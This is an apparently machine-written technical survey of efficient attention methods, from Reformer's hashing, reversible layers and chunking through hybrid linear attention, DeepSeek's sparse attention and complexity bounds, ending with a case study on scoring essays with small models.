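F and G don't have to be reversible themselves. Suppose F squares a number, G doubles it, and the inputs are x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3. Then y₁ = 5 + F(3) = 5 + 9 = 14 and y₂ = 3 + G(14) = 3 + 28 = 31. To recover the inputs, the software computes x₂ = 31 − G(14) = 31 − 28 = 3 and then x₁ = 14 − F(3) = 14 − 9 = 5. It doesn't have to undo the squaring, because it computes F(3) again and subtracts it.

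Training therefore has to keep only the final pair of vectors for each token and can rebuild the earlier pairs layer by layer, so stored activations no longer grow with depth. This takes extra computation, since each layer's F and G have to run again during the backward pass. The parameter count stays the same because Reformer gives both vectors the full width.

Kitaev and colleagues found that reversible and ordinary models had almost identical learning curves on text and images. On English-to-German translation, a large reversible model scored 29.1 BLEU, compared with 28.4 for the original large transformer of Vaswani and colleagues and 29.3 for a later, better-trained one. Because they had memory to spare, Kitaev and colleagues gave the reversible model separate matrices for its input and output vocabularies, which added parameters.

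### The feed-forward part in chunks

Reversible layers cut the 16 GB of feed-forward vectors to the 1 GB that a single layer needs. Chunking cuts this to 16 MB by processing 1,024 tokens at a time, which is possible because the feed-forward part handles each token separately. Kitaev and colleagues also chunked the model's output, where each token needs a score for every vocabulary entry. Chunking leaves the results numerically the same, whereas hashing approximates attention and reversible layers change the network.

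Each layer's parameters still take up memory. Kitaev and colleagues suggest moving them to the computer's main memory while the layer is idle. The transfer is slow, but a Reformer processes so many tokens per step that the delay matters less.

### How well the complete model worked

On image generation with sequences of about 12,000 tokens, hashed attention with eight hashes was almost as accurate as full attention. The accuracy comparisons used models with only three layers, to keep full attention practical. With the total number of tokens fixed, the speed of hashed attention stayed flat as the sequences got longer, while full attention slowed down.

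The largest Reformers had up to 20 layers. On enwik8, a test in which models predict Wikipedia text, a 12-layer Reformer trained on sequences of 65,536 tokens reached 1.19 bits per character after 20,000 steps. Bits per character is the average number of bits needed to encode each character given the model's predictions, so lower is better. Longer training and further tuning brought it down to 1.05. The largest runs had no full-attention baseline, because Kitaev and colleagues found ordinary transformers of that size too slow and memory-intensive to train. Their results therefore show that a deep Reformer can train on very long texts, but not how much accuracy a deep model loses by using hashing.

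In *Do We Need Reformer for Vision?*, El Bellaj, Cheddadi and Berber (2025) directly compared Reformer's design with full attention, although on much shorter inputs. They trained a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens, with each design, using the same depth, width, patch size and GPU.

| Images | Tokens | Reformer accuracy | Full-attention accuracy | Reformer, seconds per epoch | Full attention, seconds per epoch |
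|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 256 | 86.95% | 87.9% | 165 | 130 |
| ImageNet-100 (larger photos) | 256 | 74.2% | 76.7% | 517 | 363 |
| Retina scans | 784 | 71.0% | 74.6% | 1,430 | 1,439 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Full attention was more accurate on all three datasets and faster on two, with nearly equal times on the retina scans. (El Bellaj and colleagues write in their abstract that Reformer did better on CIFAR-10, but their results table and conclusion contradict this. They also give the full-attention time on CIFAR-10 as 100 seconds in one place and 130 in another.) On the retina scans, Reformer was also worse at finding the rarer stages of disease, and its average recall across the classes was 56.2 percent, compared with 62.6 percent for full attention.

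The speed result fits the ratio n/(6d) between the computation in the quadratic part of attention and that in the weight matrices. At 784 tokens and BERT-base's width, the ratio is about a sixth, so even removing the quadratic part entirely would save only about 15 percent of the total computation, and hashing and sorting add some back. This experiment is a good reason not to use Reformer for ordinary images, but it provides little evidence about texts of 64,000 tokens.

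### Hashing the cache

Later work uses hashing to speed up text generation. A decoder reads its key-value cache for every new token, which takes much of the generation time when the text is long. If each key has a short hash code, the software can use the codes to select the tokens likely to be relevant, then read the full keys and values for only those tokens.

Most existing models were trained with separate matrices for queries and keys, so they can't use Reformer's shared matrix. Chen, Sadhukhan and colleagues (2024), in *MagicPIG*, found that queries and keys in such models often point in nearly opposite directions. As a result, hashing retrieved less than 0.1 percent of the keys, and accuracy on a retrieval test fell almost to zero. They fixed this by subtracting the average key from every key. This spreads the keys out without changing the attention weights, because it shifts all of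 a query's scores by the same amount.

MagicPIG gives each key a code of K bits in each of L tables. Every bit records on which side of a random plane the key lies. The system retrieves a key if its code matches the query's in at least two tables. For a key at angle θ to the query, the probability u of this is:

p = 1 − θ/π

u = 1 − (1 − p^K)^L − L · p^K · (1 − p^K)^(L−1)

With K = 10 and L = 150, a key at 60 degrees from the query has a 74 percent chance of retrieval, and one at 90 degrees has about a 1 percent chance. MagicPIG divides each retrieved key's weight by this probability, u, so that keys unlikely to be retrieved count for more and compensate for similar keys that were missed. Reformer does not make this correction.

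MagicPIG cut the attention arithmetic in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to about 4 percent of that in full attention, and the model's average score on long-text tests fell from 88.7 to 87.6. Its score on school mathematics problems fell further, from 77.6 to 72.7, at a setting that used slightly less arithmetic. Throughput rose by a factor of 1.5 to 5, partly because moving the cache to main memory made room for larger batches.

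Random planes need long codes because they ignore where the keys lie. *Training-Free Hashing-Based Attention via Binary Principal Components* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) computes codes from the keys and needs only 64 bits, compared with over 1,000 for MagicPIG. The method generated text 3.56 times as fast as full attention with FlashAttention. *Spotlight Attention* (2025) trains a small network to produce the codes. *SOCKET* (2026) keeps random projections but spreads each query over several buckets with different probabilities, which should help with near misses like tokens 4 and 6.

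Codes of this kind also discard a key's length, but a long key can score highly even if it points somewhat away from the query. Reformer avoids this by making all keys the same length. *HHR* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first discards blocks of keys whose highest possible score is too low, then applies a learned hash to the rest. With 128,000 tokens in the cache, this made generation up to 3.3 times as fast.

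### Reversible layers and chunking in current training

Gal, Eliasof and colleagues (2025), in *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning*, built reversible versions of GPT-2 with a different update rule that computes each layer's output from the outputs of the previous two layers. On an 80 GB GPU, the largest batch that fit rose from 26 to 257. Recomputing the activations typically adds 30 to 50 percent to the work, but the larger batches still raised training throughput by 21 percent with 16 layers and by 101 percent with 96. At 124 million parameters, the main reversible model had a slightly higher validation loss than the ordinary one (2.915 against 2.902), but at 772 million its loss was lower (2.618 against 2.699).

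These memory savings are relative to a model that stores all its activations. Many developers already use activation checkpointing, which keeps some activations and recomputes the others, so their gain from switching to Reformer would probably be smaller.

Shravan (2026), in *Reversible Foundations*, used this design to train a 120-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on a single machine with eight GPUs, combining it with compressed expert weights and small trainable updates like LoRA's. On 40 GB GPUs, the ordinary version of an early 1.8-billion-parameter model could train with batches of up to 8, while the reversible version could use batches of 32. On 80 GB GPUs, the ordinary version could also use batches of 32 and ran faster, so Shravan trained the 1.8-billion-parameter model without reversible layers. The larger models' losses can't be compared with those of ordinary versions,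 which would not have fit on the machine. *RevFFN* (2025) applies reversible layers to fine-tuning mixture-of-experts models, but splits each token's vector into two halves instead of using two full-width vectors.

Of Reformer's methods, chunking has changed the least since. *Arctic Long Sequence Training* (Bekman, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2025) uses exact attention and activation checkpointing, but processes the feed-forward part and the output scores in pieces. Chunking the feed-forward part cut memory use about tenfold for one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama with 256,000 tokens. *Untied Ulysses* (2026) uses the same code for long-text training.

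How much chunking helps depends on what else fills the memory. On eight GPUs, chunking the output scores raised the longest trainable text from 32,000 to 160,000 tokens. After Bekman and colleagues also split the text across the GPUs, chunking the feed-forward part raised the limit only from 1.1 to 1.2 million tokens. Once they also moved the stored activations to main memory, the same chunking raised the limit from 2.4 to 3.7 million.

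## Long inputs: how efficient attention has fared in tests

By the end of 2020, Reformer was one of about a dozen designs for making attention cheaper on long inputs. Longformer and BigBird fix in advance which tokens may attend to which. In Longformer each token attends to a window of neighbours, and a few global tokens attend to the whole text and are visible from everywhere. BigBird adds some random connections. Linformer and Performer approximate the attention matrix as a whole. Linformer squeezes the keys and values of the text into a fixed number of rows. Performer replaces softmax with a product of two functions, one of the query and one of the key, so that the model can sum over the keys once and reuse the sum for every query. S4 and Mamba, which came later, don't compare pairs of tokens at all. They read the text in order and update a state of fixed size. With u for the input, x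 for the state and y for the output at step n, the simplest version is:

x(n) = A · x(n−1) + B · u(n)

y(n) = C · x(n)

The state is the same size after a million tokens as after ten, but it has to hold everything the model will need later.

### Long Range Arena

The early papers each used their own tasks, so their results didn't show which design was best. In *Long Range Arena*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020) tested ten efficient models and full attention on the same six tasks. They kept the number of layers and similar settings fixed and trained every model from scratch on each task.

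| Task | What the model must do | Input length |
|---|---|---|
| ListOps | Work out a nested expression such as [MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0], with ten possible answers | up to 2,000 |
| Text | Say whether a film review is positive, reading it one character at a time | 4,000 |
| Retrieval | Say whether one scientific paper cites another, also by character | 2 × 4,000 |
| Image | Classify a small photo from a list of its pixels, with ten classes | 1,024 |
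| Pathfinder | Say whether a dashed line connects two dots in a picture | 1,024 |
| Path-X | The same with a larger picture | 16,384 |

No model did better than guessing on Path-X, so the averages below cover the other five tasks. Speeds are relative to full attention at the same length.

| Model | Average score | Speed at 1,000 tokens | Speed at 4,000 tokens | Memory at 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
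| BigBird | 55.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 GB |
| Full attention | 54.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9.5 GB |
| Performer | 51.4 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 1.1 GB |
| Linformer | 51.4 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 1.0 GB |
| Reformer | 50.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 GB |
| Window of neighbours only | 46.1 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 1.4 GB |

Longformer averaged 53.5, but Tay and colleagues give no speed for it. Only BigBird beat full attention, by 0.6 points, and it was barely faster at 4,000 tokens. Reformer used a quarter of full attention's memory but was slower at every length they timed. The later experiments on images agree: on inputs of a few hundred tokens, hashing and sorting took more time than they saved. If Reformer is ever faster than full attention, it is on inputs longer than those in this comparison.

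Performer looks like the better trade-off, running 5.7 times as fast as full attention with an average score three points lower. The drop comes entirely from ListOps, where Performer scored 18.0 and full attention scored 36.4. On the other four tasks, Performer averaged slightly higher than full attention.

### Would other tasks have given another winner?

The ranking changes with the choice of tasks. In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues recalculated it for different subsets of the tasks. BigBird ranked first overall but won none of the five individual tasks, which were won by four other models. Without ListOps, the Sparse Transformer, a fixed-pattern model, rises from eighth of eleven to first, and full attention drops from second to fifth. The top three averages are then within 0.03 points of one another, so their order means very little.

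The text tasks also get their length in an unusual way, by having the model read characters instead of words. This matters to anyone choosing a model for real documents, because most of the difficulty is in assembling the characters into words, which an ordinary language model never has to do. Tay and colleagues note that models without pretraining reach accuracies in the high 80s when they read the same film reviews as words, compared with the mid-60s for characters.

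Training from scratch is a larger problem. By 2022, S4 averaged 86 on the benchmark, where the original transformer had scored 54, and researchers cited this gap as a reason to look for replacements for attention. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) suspected that the gap came from the training instead. Without adding any data, they first pretrained each model to predict hidden tokens or the next token in the task's own training inputs, then trained it on the labels. This raised the average from 53.7 to 81.3 for transformers of the size that Tay and colleagues had used. These averages include Path-X, with guessing scored as 50.

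They then compared larger transformers with S4:

| Task | Transformer, from scratch | Transformer, pretrained | S4, from scratch | S4, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 47.9 | 61.5 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| Text | 79.1 | 91.0 | 86.8 | 90.3 |
| Retrieval | 82.3 | 91.6 | 90.9 | 88.7 |
| Image | 75.0 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| Pathfinder | 76.6 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.9 |
| Path-X | 84.7 | 93.0 | 96.4 | 96.9 |
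| Average | 74.3 | 86.2 | 86.1 | 86.8 |

S4 leads by 11.8 points when both models start from scratch and by 0.5 when both are pretrained. Amos and colleagues report large gains from pretraining even when the total computation was the same. Without any pretraining, the larger transformer with a newer way of marking positions also scored about 20 points higher than the original one, so the 2020 scores were low partly because the models were small.

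Long Range Arena seems to have mostly measured how well a design learns from a few tens of thousands of labelled examples without pretraining. S4's structure gives it a good starting point for that, and pretraining gives a transformer one too. Nearly everyone who uses a language model starts from a pretrained one, so the relevant comparison is the one made after pretraining.

S4 keeps an advantage on the longest inputs. Full attention required too much computation for Amos and colleagues to use on Path-X, so they let each block of 4,096 pixels attend only to itself and its neighbours. On a larger version with 65,536 pixels, pretraining raised S4's score from 67.8 to 87.1 percent, but they have no transformer score for comparison.

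For real documents, the option that needs the least computation is to read only part of the text. *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers* (Park, Vyas and Shah, 2022) compared Longformer and other long-text models with a plain BERT that read the first 512 tokens, sometimes together with selected sentences from the rest. The plain versions often did as well or better, and no long-text model was consistently ahead. *Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification* (Dai, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2022) found a clear benefit from reading more of the text. But a model can get this benefit without special attention by splitting the document into segments, encoding each with an ordinary transformer and combining the results, which was competitive with sparse attention in the paper's experiments. Truncation is reasonable when the opening of a document is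 enough to identify its class, but it is a bad choice when the evidence may be anywhere in the text.

### FlashAttention: the exact result without the matrix

While researchers were comparing approximations, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) made exact attention much faster in *FlashAttention*. A GPU has a large main memory and a small, much faster memory next to its arithmetic units. Ordinary attention code spends more time moving numbers to and from main memory than computing them, because it writes out the full matrix of scores, reads it back to apply softmax, writes out the resulting weights and reads them again to average the values.

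FlashAttention instead loads a block of keys and values into the fast memory, uses it and discards it. The difficulty is that softmax divides by a sum over all the scores, which the software doesn't know until it reaches the last block. It therefore keeps three running quantities for each query: the highest score so far, m; the sum of the exponentials, ℓ; and the weighted sum of the values, o. For a new block with scores s and values v, it computes:

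m′ = max(m, highest s in the block)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) · ℓ + Σ e^(s − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′) · o + Σ e^(s − m′) · v

After the last block, the output is o / ℓ.

Suppose a query has four keys whose scores have the exponentials 2, 4, 8 and 2, and whose values are 8, 4, 2 and 16. The exponentials add up to 16, so ordinary softmax gives the weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, and the output is 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5. FlashAttention, with blocks of two keys, proceeds like this:

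1. In the first block the largest exponential is 4. Dividing by it leaves 0.5 and 1, so ℓ = 1.5 and o = 0.5 · 8 + 1 · 4 = 8.
2. In the second block the largest is 8, twice the old maximum, so the software halves both totals to 0.75 and 4.
3. It adds the second block's contributions. The scaled exponentials are 1 and 0.25, so ℓ = 0.75 + 1.25 = 2 and o = 4 + 1 · 2 + 0.25 · 16 = 10.
4. The output is 10 / 2 = 5, as before.

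Training has to recompute the attention scores, which slightly increases the number of operations, but the extra memory grows only in proportion to the input length.

Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast this way, with texts of 1,000 tokens. On the Long Range Arena tasks, their exact attention was 2.4 times as fast as ordinary attention, compared with 2.5 times for Linformer, 1.8 for Performer and 1.3 for Reformer. For texts of a few thousand tokens, exact attention was now about as fast as the best approximation, and it no longer needed the 9.5 GB that had made it look impractical at 4,000 tokens. There was then much less reason to use fixed patterns or approximations at these lengths.

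At much greater lengths, the amount of computation is the problem. When a decoder with vectors of length 4,096 reads a million tokens, it uses about 20 times as many operations to compare tokens as to apply all its weight matrices. Generating text is also slow, because the model reads its whole key-value cache for each new token. For these reasons, the leading developers of open models returned to efficient attention in 2025, with inputs a hundred times as long as those in Long Range Arena.

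### Mixing linear and full attention

Some models use a fixed-size state in most layers and full attention in the rest. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) says such hybrids are meant to keep the ability to retrieve details from a long text while making the model cheaper to run. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both from 2025, have three linear-attention layers, which use a fixed-size state, for every full-attention layer.

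Their linear layers store a matrix W that maps keys to values. The simplest form of linear attention adds each new value to whatever W already returns for that key. If W returns 3 for a key of length one and the new value is 5, it will then return 8. The delta rule writes only the difference, 2, so that W returns 5. In the notation of *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), slightly simplified, the update for a key k and a value v is:

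W′ = W·D + β · (v − W·D·k) · kᵀ

β controls how much of the correction the layer writes, and D makes old entries fade. In Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen3-Next uses, every part of the memory in an attention head fades at the same rate. Kimi Delta Attention has a separate rate for each dimension of the key, so it can keep some kinds of information and let others go.

The finer control seems to help. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compared the two in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Kimi's version lowered the loss by about 0.02, raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points, and raised the score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro by 5 points. These results can help a developer choose a linear layer, but they don't show how the hybrid compares with full attention.

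*Kimi Linear* (Kimi Team, 2025) compares a hybrid with a full-attention model trained with the same recipe. Each has 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. The hybrid did better on short texts, on long ones and in reinforcement learning. At 128,000 tokens it scored 84.3 on RULER, a set of retrieval tests, and ran about four times as fast as the full-attention model. Only a quarter of the hybrid's layers keep a cache that grows with the input, which cuts the cache by up to 75 percent. With a million tokens, it generated text up to six times as fast.

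Qwen3-Next's figures look even better but are weaker evidence for efficient attention. Alibaba (2025) said the model matched or beat its 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 at less than a tenth of the training cost, with over ten times the throughput on texts longer than 32,000 tokens. But Qwen3-Next activates only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, while the older model uses all 32 billion, so much of the saving does not come from attention.

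*Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that the purely recurrent and convolutional models it reviews, which have no full-attention layers, have stayed below 15 billion parameters, and that their ability to use long texts is either limited or known only from synthetic tasks. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation. Linear layers are good at knowledge and at skills that need only a very short context, but they learn to recall something from more than a few hundred tokens back far more slowly than attention does. Even much longer training would probably not let them replace attention over a million tokens. On this view, a hybrid relies on full attention to use distant text, although designers of hybrids usually promote the linear layers for that purpose. The paper proposes an experiment with hybrids that would test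 this prediction directly.

#### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax had put linear attention into a very large model before either of these. Seven of every eight layers in its MiniMax-01, released in January 2025, used linear attention. Its M2 model, released that October, used full attention in every layer, and the company explained the change in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (2025).

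The hybrid seemed to match full attention on the benchmarks the company's engineers used during development, such as MMLU and a set of mathematics problems. At larger scale, it was clearly weaker at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. The company also found the software for linear attention immature. Storing the state at low precision reduced accuracy, and standard ways to speed up generation, such as reusing the cache when two requests begin with the same text, needed new engineering. These problems made it hard to turn the theoretical saving into lower costs.

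According to *HydraHead* (2026), several groups besides MiniMax found hybrids of linear and full attention hard to train and settled on full or sparse attention. *HydraHead* proposes a finer mixture, chosen head by head. It identifies the heads in a trained model that retrieve exact details, keeps full attention for those and converts the others to linear attention.

These reports are hard to reconcile with Kimi's results. The Kimi comparison is better controlled, but it used a model with only 3 billion active parameters. MiniMax says its problem appeared only at larger scale, on tasks that the usual benchmarks missed. MiniMax also used an older kind of linear attention without the delta rule. Moonshot evidently trusts its result, since its much newer Kimi-K3 is again a hybrid. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 is also a hybrid. Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss keep some full-attention layers too, but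 limit the others to a window of neighbouring tokens, much as Longformer did.

### Learning which tokens to read

DeepSeek's approach is closer to Reformer's. Its sparse attention selects the tokens likely to matter to a query and ignores the rest, but it chooses them with a small trained network, the indexer, instead of Reformer's random hashing. In V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, the indexer gives every earlier token a rough score, and the attention layer uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. The indexer's work still grows with the square of the input length, but each comparison takes very little computation.

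DeepSeek trained this model the same way as its full-attention predecessor, V3.1-Terminus, so that the two would be comparable. Both scored 85.0 on MMLU-Pro. The sparse model was slightly ahead on a mathematics competition (89.3 against 88.4) and slightly behind on graduate-level science questions (79.9 against 80.7). At this size, sparse attention seems to reduce quality very little, if at all, on tests of this kind.

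*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further by merging neighbouring tokens in the cache before the selection. In some layers, the text is compressed moderately and the indexer picks the most relevant entries. These layers also attend to the most recent tokens uncompressed, since nearby details matter most. Other layers compress the text much more heavily and attend to all of it. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that the smaller version, V4-Flash, has 21 layers of the first kind, which select 512 entries, and 20 of the second, in which one entry stands for 128 tokens. In those 20 layers, a million tokens become about 7,800 entries, few enough for full attention.

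DeepSeek estimates the cost of generating one token after a million others, relative to V3.2:

| Model | Active parameters | Operations | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 27% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 10% | 7% |

V3.2 already used sparse attention, so the saving compared with full attention must be even larger. Before fine-tuning, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most of the company's tests, but this improvement is harder to attribute to the attention because V4 also has a new optimizer, hyper-connections between its layers and new training data.

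Other developers have followed with sparse attention methods of their own. MiniMax described its method in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) and released MiniMax-M3, a model that uses it. This is the second time MiniMax has given up full attention, but this time the replacement still keeps the individual tokens and looks them up. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) also lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which introduced a design called Qwen Sparse Attention.

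### Does attention have to be quadratic?

All these models save work by computing something other than full attention. Theorists have asked whether an algorithm could compute full attention exactly, or approximate it closely, in much less than quadratic time. For several years the answer appeared to be no, given one widely held assumption.

The assumption was the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). It concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula whose clauses each contain k variables. Under SETH, no algorithm for large k is substantially faster than trying all 2^n assignments of the n variables. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (September 2026) connects this to attention by turning two lists of binary vectors into queries and keys, so that the largest attention scores belong to the closest pairs. A fast algorithm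 for attention would then find close pairs quickly, which would give a fast algorithm for k-SAT and contradict SETH. The proof covers even very rough approximations.

It strengthened a 2023 result by Alman and Song, who had found a sharp threshold for n tokens and vectors whose dimension grows like log n. If the numbers in the queries and keys stay well below √(log n), an algorithm can approximate attention in almost linear time, because small numbers keep the softmax fairly flat and a simple polynomial can then replace the exponential. Once the numbers reach about √(log n), a few keys can dominate, and approximating attention takes essentially quadratic time under SETH.

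In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted SETH, along with the weaker hypothesis it implies. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, leaving out smaller factors, as:

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

This eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every positive c, so the lower bounds on attention that assumed SETH are no longer supported. As Fortnow points out, though, a consequence of a false hypothesis can still be true. The new algorithm also doesn't provide a faster way to compute attention, because the proofs show that fast attention would give fast k-SAT, not the reverse. It would not be practical either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that could fit into a computer.

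Some of the lower bounds don't need SETH, only the assumption that the orthogonal vectors problem is hard. In this problem, one is given two lists of n binary vectors and must find one vector from each list such that the two never have a 1 in the same position. SETH implied the conjecture that this takes close to n² steps. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, writes that the conjecture remains open and that the new k-SAT algorithms are not known to give a faster solution. He also proves, without any unproven assumption, that circuits with a fixed number of layers need nearly n² gates for the problem when the vectors are long enough. This gives the conjecture some support but is far from a proof, because general computers are more powerful than such circuits.

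*Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) lists the bounds on attention that rest on an assumption about orthogonal vectors. One, from 2023, applies when the vectors' length d grows faster than log n, and later work extends it to lengths that grow arbitrarily slowly. These results are the same as they were before October, but researchers now have one less reason to believe the assumption.

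When d stays fixed, attention does not have to be fully quadratic. Huang and Chen give an algorithm that computes it to high precision in a time of roughly:

n^(2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1))

The running time is almost linear for vectors of two or three numbers and n^(4/3) for vectors of four or five. The paper also shows that attention can solve an old geometry problem, finding the point with the largest dot product for each query. With a sharp enough softmax, nearly all of the weight goes to the best match, so the match can be read from the output. An attention algorithm with a better exponent in four or more dimensions would therefore also beat the best known algorithms for the geometry problem. This obstacle does not depend on SETH.

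The exponent approaches 2 quickly as the vectors get longer. For BERT-base, whose attention heads use vectors of 64 numbers, it is 1.94. With 65,536 tokens, that would take roughly half as many steps as an exponent of 2, but the factors that the formula leaves out would very likely add more steps than this removes.

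## A worked test: scoring student essays with small models

Ormerod, Malhotra and Jafari (2021), in *Automated essay scoring using efficient transformer-based language models*, tested ALBERT, ELECTRA, MobileBERT and Reformer on scoring student essays. They set out to "challenge the paradigm in NLP that bigger is better", and considered only models with at most a quarter of BERT-base's parameters. They thought a small model might even have an advantage, because there are few essays to train on and students make many spelling mistakes.

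### The essays and the metric

The essays come from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a 2012 competition, and answer eight different prompts. One prompt asks for a letter to a newspaper about the effects of computers, another for a story about patience. The first seven prompts have between 1,569 and 1,805 essays each, with average lengths of 150 to 350 words. Prompt 8 has 723 essays, which average 650 words. Two people rated each essay, and the model has to predict the final score that combines their ratings. The scale for this score runs from 0 to 3 for some prompts and from 10 to 60 for prompt 8.

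Researchers usually train a separate model for each prompt and use the same five splits of the data. Each split uses 60 percent of the essays for training, 20 percent for choosing settings and 20 percent for testing, and researchers report the average result over the five. For prompt 8, that leaves about 430 training essays.

The metric is quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. For K possible scores, its standard form is:

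κ = 1 − Σ w(i,j) · O(i,j) / Σ w(i,j) · E(i,j)

w(i,j) = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

O(i,j) is the number of essays with final score i that the model scored as j. E(i,j) is the number expected if the model's scores were shuffled at random among the essays. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the weights grow with the square of the error, a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error.

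Suppose a model scores ten essays on a scale from 0 to 2:

| | Model: 0 | Model: 1 | Model: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Final score 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Final score 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Four essays are off by one point, and each has a weight of 1/4, so the observed sum is 1. If the scores were paired at random, an average of 4.8 essays would be off by one point and 1.8 by two, so the expected sum is 4.8/4 + 1.8 = 3. Kappa is therefore 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that gave every essay a 1 would be exactly right on four essays out of ten and never off by more than one point, but its kappa would be 0.

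### What the small models scored

The speeds below are relative to BERT-base, and the last column is the published average kappa over the eight prompts.

| Model | Parameters | Training speed | Running speed | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.758 |
| ALBERT-base | 12 million | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.763 |
| ALBERT-large | 18 million | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.763 |
| MobileBERT | 24 million | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.762 |
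| ELECTRA-Small | 14 million | 3.8 | 2.4 | 0.759 |
| Reformer | 16 million | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.713 |
| ELECTRA-Small and MobileBERT | 38 million | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.774 |

The last row is an ensemble, which averages the two models' predictions. A larger ensemble of the best models reached 0.782.

ALBERT-base had the fewest parameters but ran no faster than BERT, as expected with shared layers. ELECTRA-Small scored almost the same and ran more than twice as fast. ALBERT's small size helps with storage, because each of the eight prompts has its own model. At four bytes per parameter, eight BERTs take up about 3.5 GB and eight ALBERTs less than 0.4 GB.

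### Did they really beat BERT?

That table wrongly gives BERT's average as 0.758. The eight scores that Ormerod and colleagues list for it average 0.748, which is also the average in the paper they took the scores from, *Language models and Automated Essay Scoring* (Rodriguez, Jafari and Ormerod, 2019). In that earlier study, an ensemble of BERT and another large model, XLNet, averaged 0.758, so the figure probably came from the wrong row.

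With the correction, the lead of the small models other than Reformer over BERT grows from almost nothing to between 0.012 and 0.016. But most of this lead comes from prompt 8, where BERT scored 0.596 and these three small models scored 0.700 to 0.731. On the other seven prompts, BERT averages 0.769, slightly ahead of MobileBERT (0.767) and ELECTRA-Small (0.766) and slightly behind ALBERT-base (0.772).

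Prompt 8 has the longest essays and the fewest examples, and small models may cope better with either or both, but the two studies also trained their models differently. Rodriguez and colleagues treated every possible score as a separate category. On a scale from 10 to 60, that can mean 51 categories for about 430 training essays, and the training loss treats a prediction of 41 for an essay scored 40 as no better than a prediction of 60. Ormerod and colleagues trained their small models to predict a number and penalised the squared error, so predictions further from the true score were penalised more.

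In *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring Performance via Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2020) had already trained a plain BERT-base with squared error on the same splits. It scored 0.725 on prompt 8 and averaged 0.768, higher than any single small model. Ormerod and colleagues cite this paper but list its improved system, not the plain BERT. In *Neural Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Handcrafted Features*, Uto, Xie and Ueno (2020) also trained a plain BERT-base with squared error but got much lower scores, so the choice of loss can't be the whole explanation.

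| Model | Prompts 1 to 7 | Prompt 8 | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, Rodriguez and colleagues | 0.769 | 0.596 | 0.748 |
| BERT-base, Yang and colleagues | 0.774 | 0.725 | 0.768 |
| BERT-base, Uto and colleagues | 0.735 | 0.540 | 0.711 |
| ALBERT-base | 0.772 | 0.700 | 0.763 |
| MobileBERT | 0.767 | 0.731 | 0.762 |
| ELECTRA-Small | 0.766 | 0.715 | 0.759 |

Three groups got averages from 0.711 to 0.768 with the same pretrained model, while the three small designs differ from one another by only 0.004. Ormerod and colleagues didn't train a BERT themselves in the same way as the small models, so their experiment can't show that any small model is better than BERT. It does show that models with a ninth to a fifth of BERT's parameters can come within 0.01 of the best plain BERT on this task, which would be close enough for many users.

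The ensemble of ELECTRA-Small and MobileBERT is better evidence for small models. It takes about as long to run as one BERT but has a third as many parameters, and it scored 0.774, slightly above even the plain BERT of Yang and colleagues.

### A low result for Reformer

Reformer scored 0.713, well below the others, and only 0.548 on prompt 8, where its ability to read long texts should have been most useful. But Ormerod and colleagues had to pretrain it themselves, using one GPU to train a six-layer model with vectors of length 512 on student essays. Large companies had pretrained the other models with far more computation. The low score could come from hashed attention, the weaker pretraining or both, and Ormerod and colleagues say that better training might improve it.

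Most of the essays were also too short to benefit much from Reformer's longer input limit. Reformer could process 1,024 tokens, but an essay of 150 or 350 words usually fits within BERT's limit of 512.

### How much does size matter on these essays?

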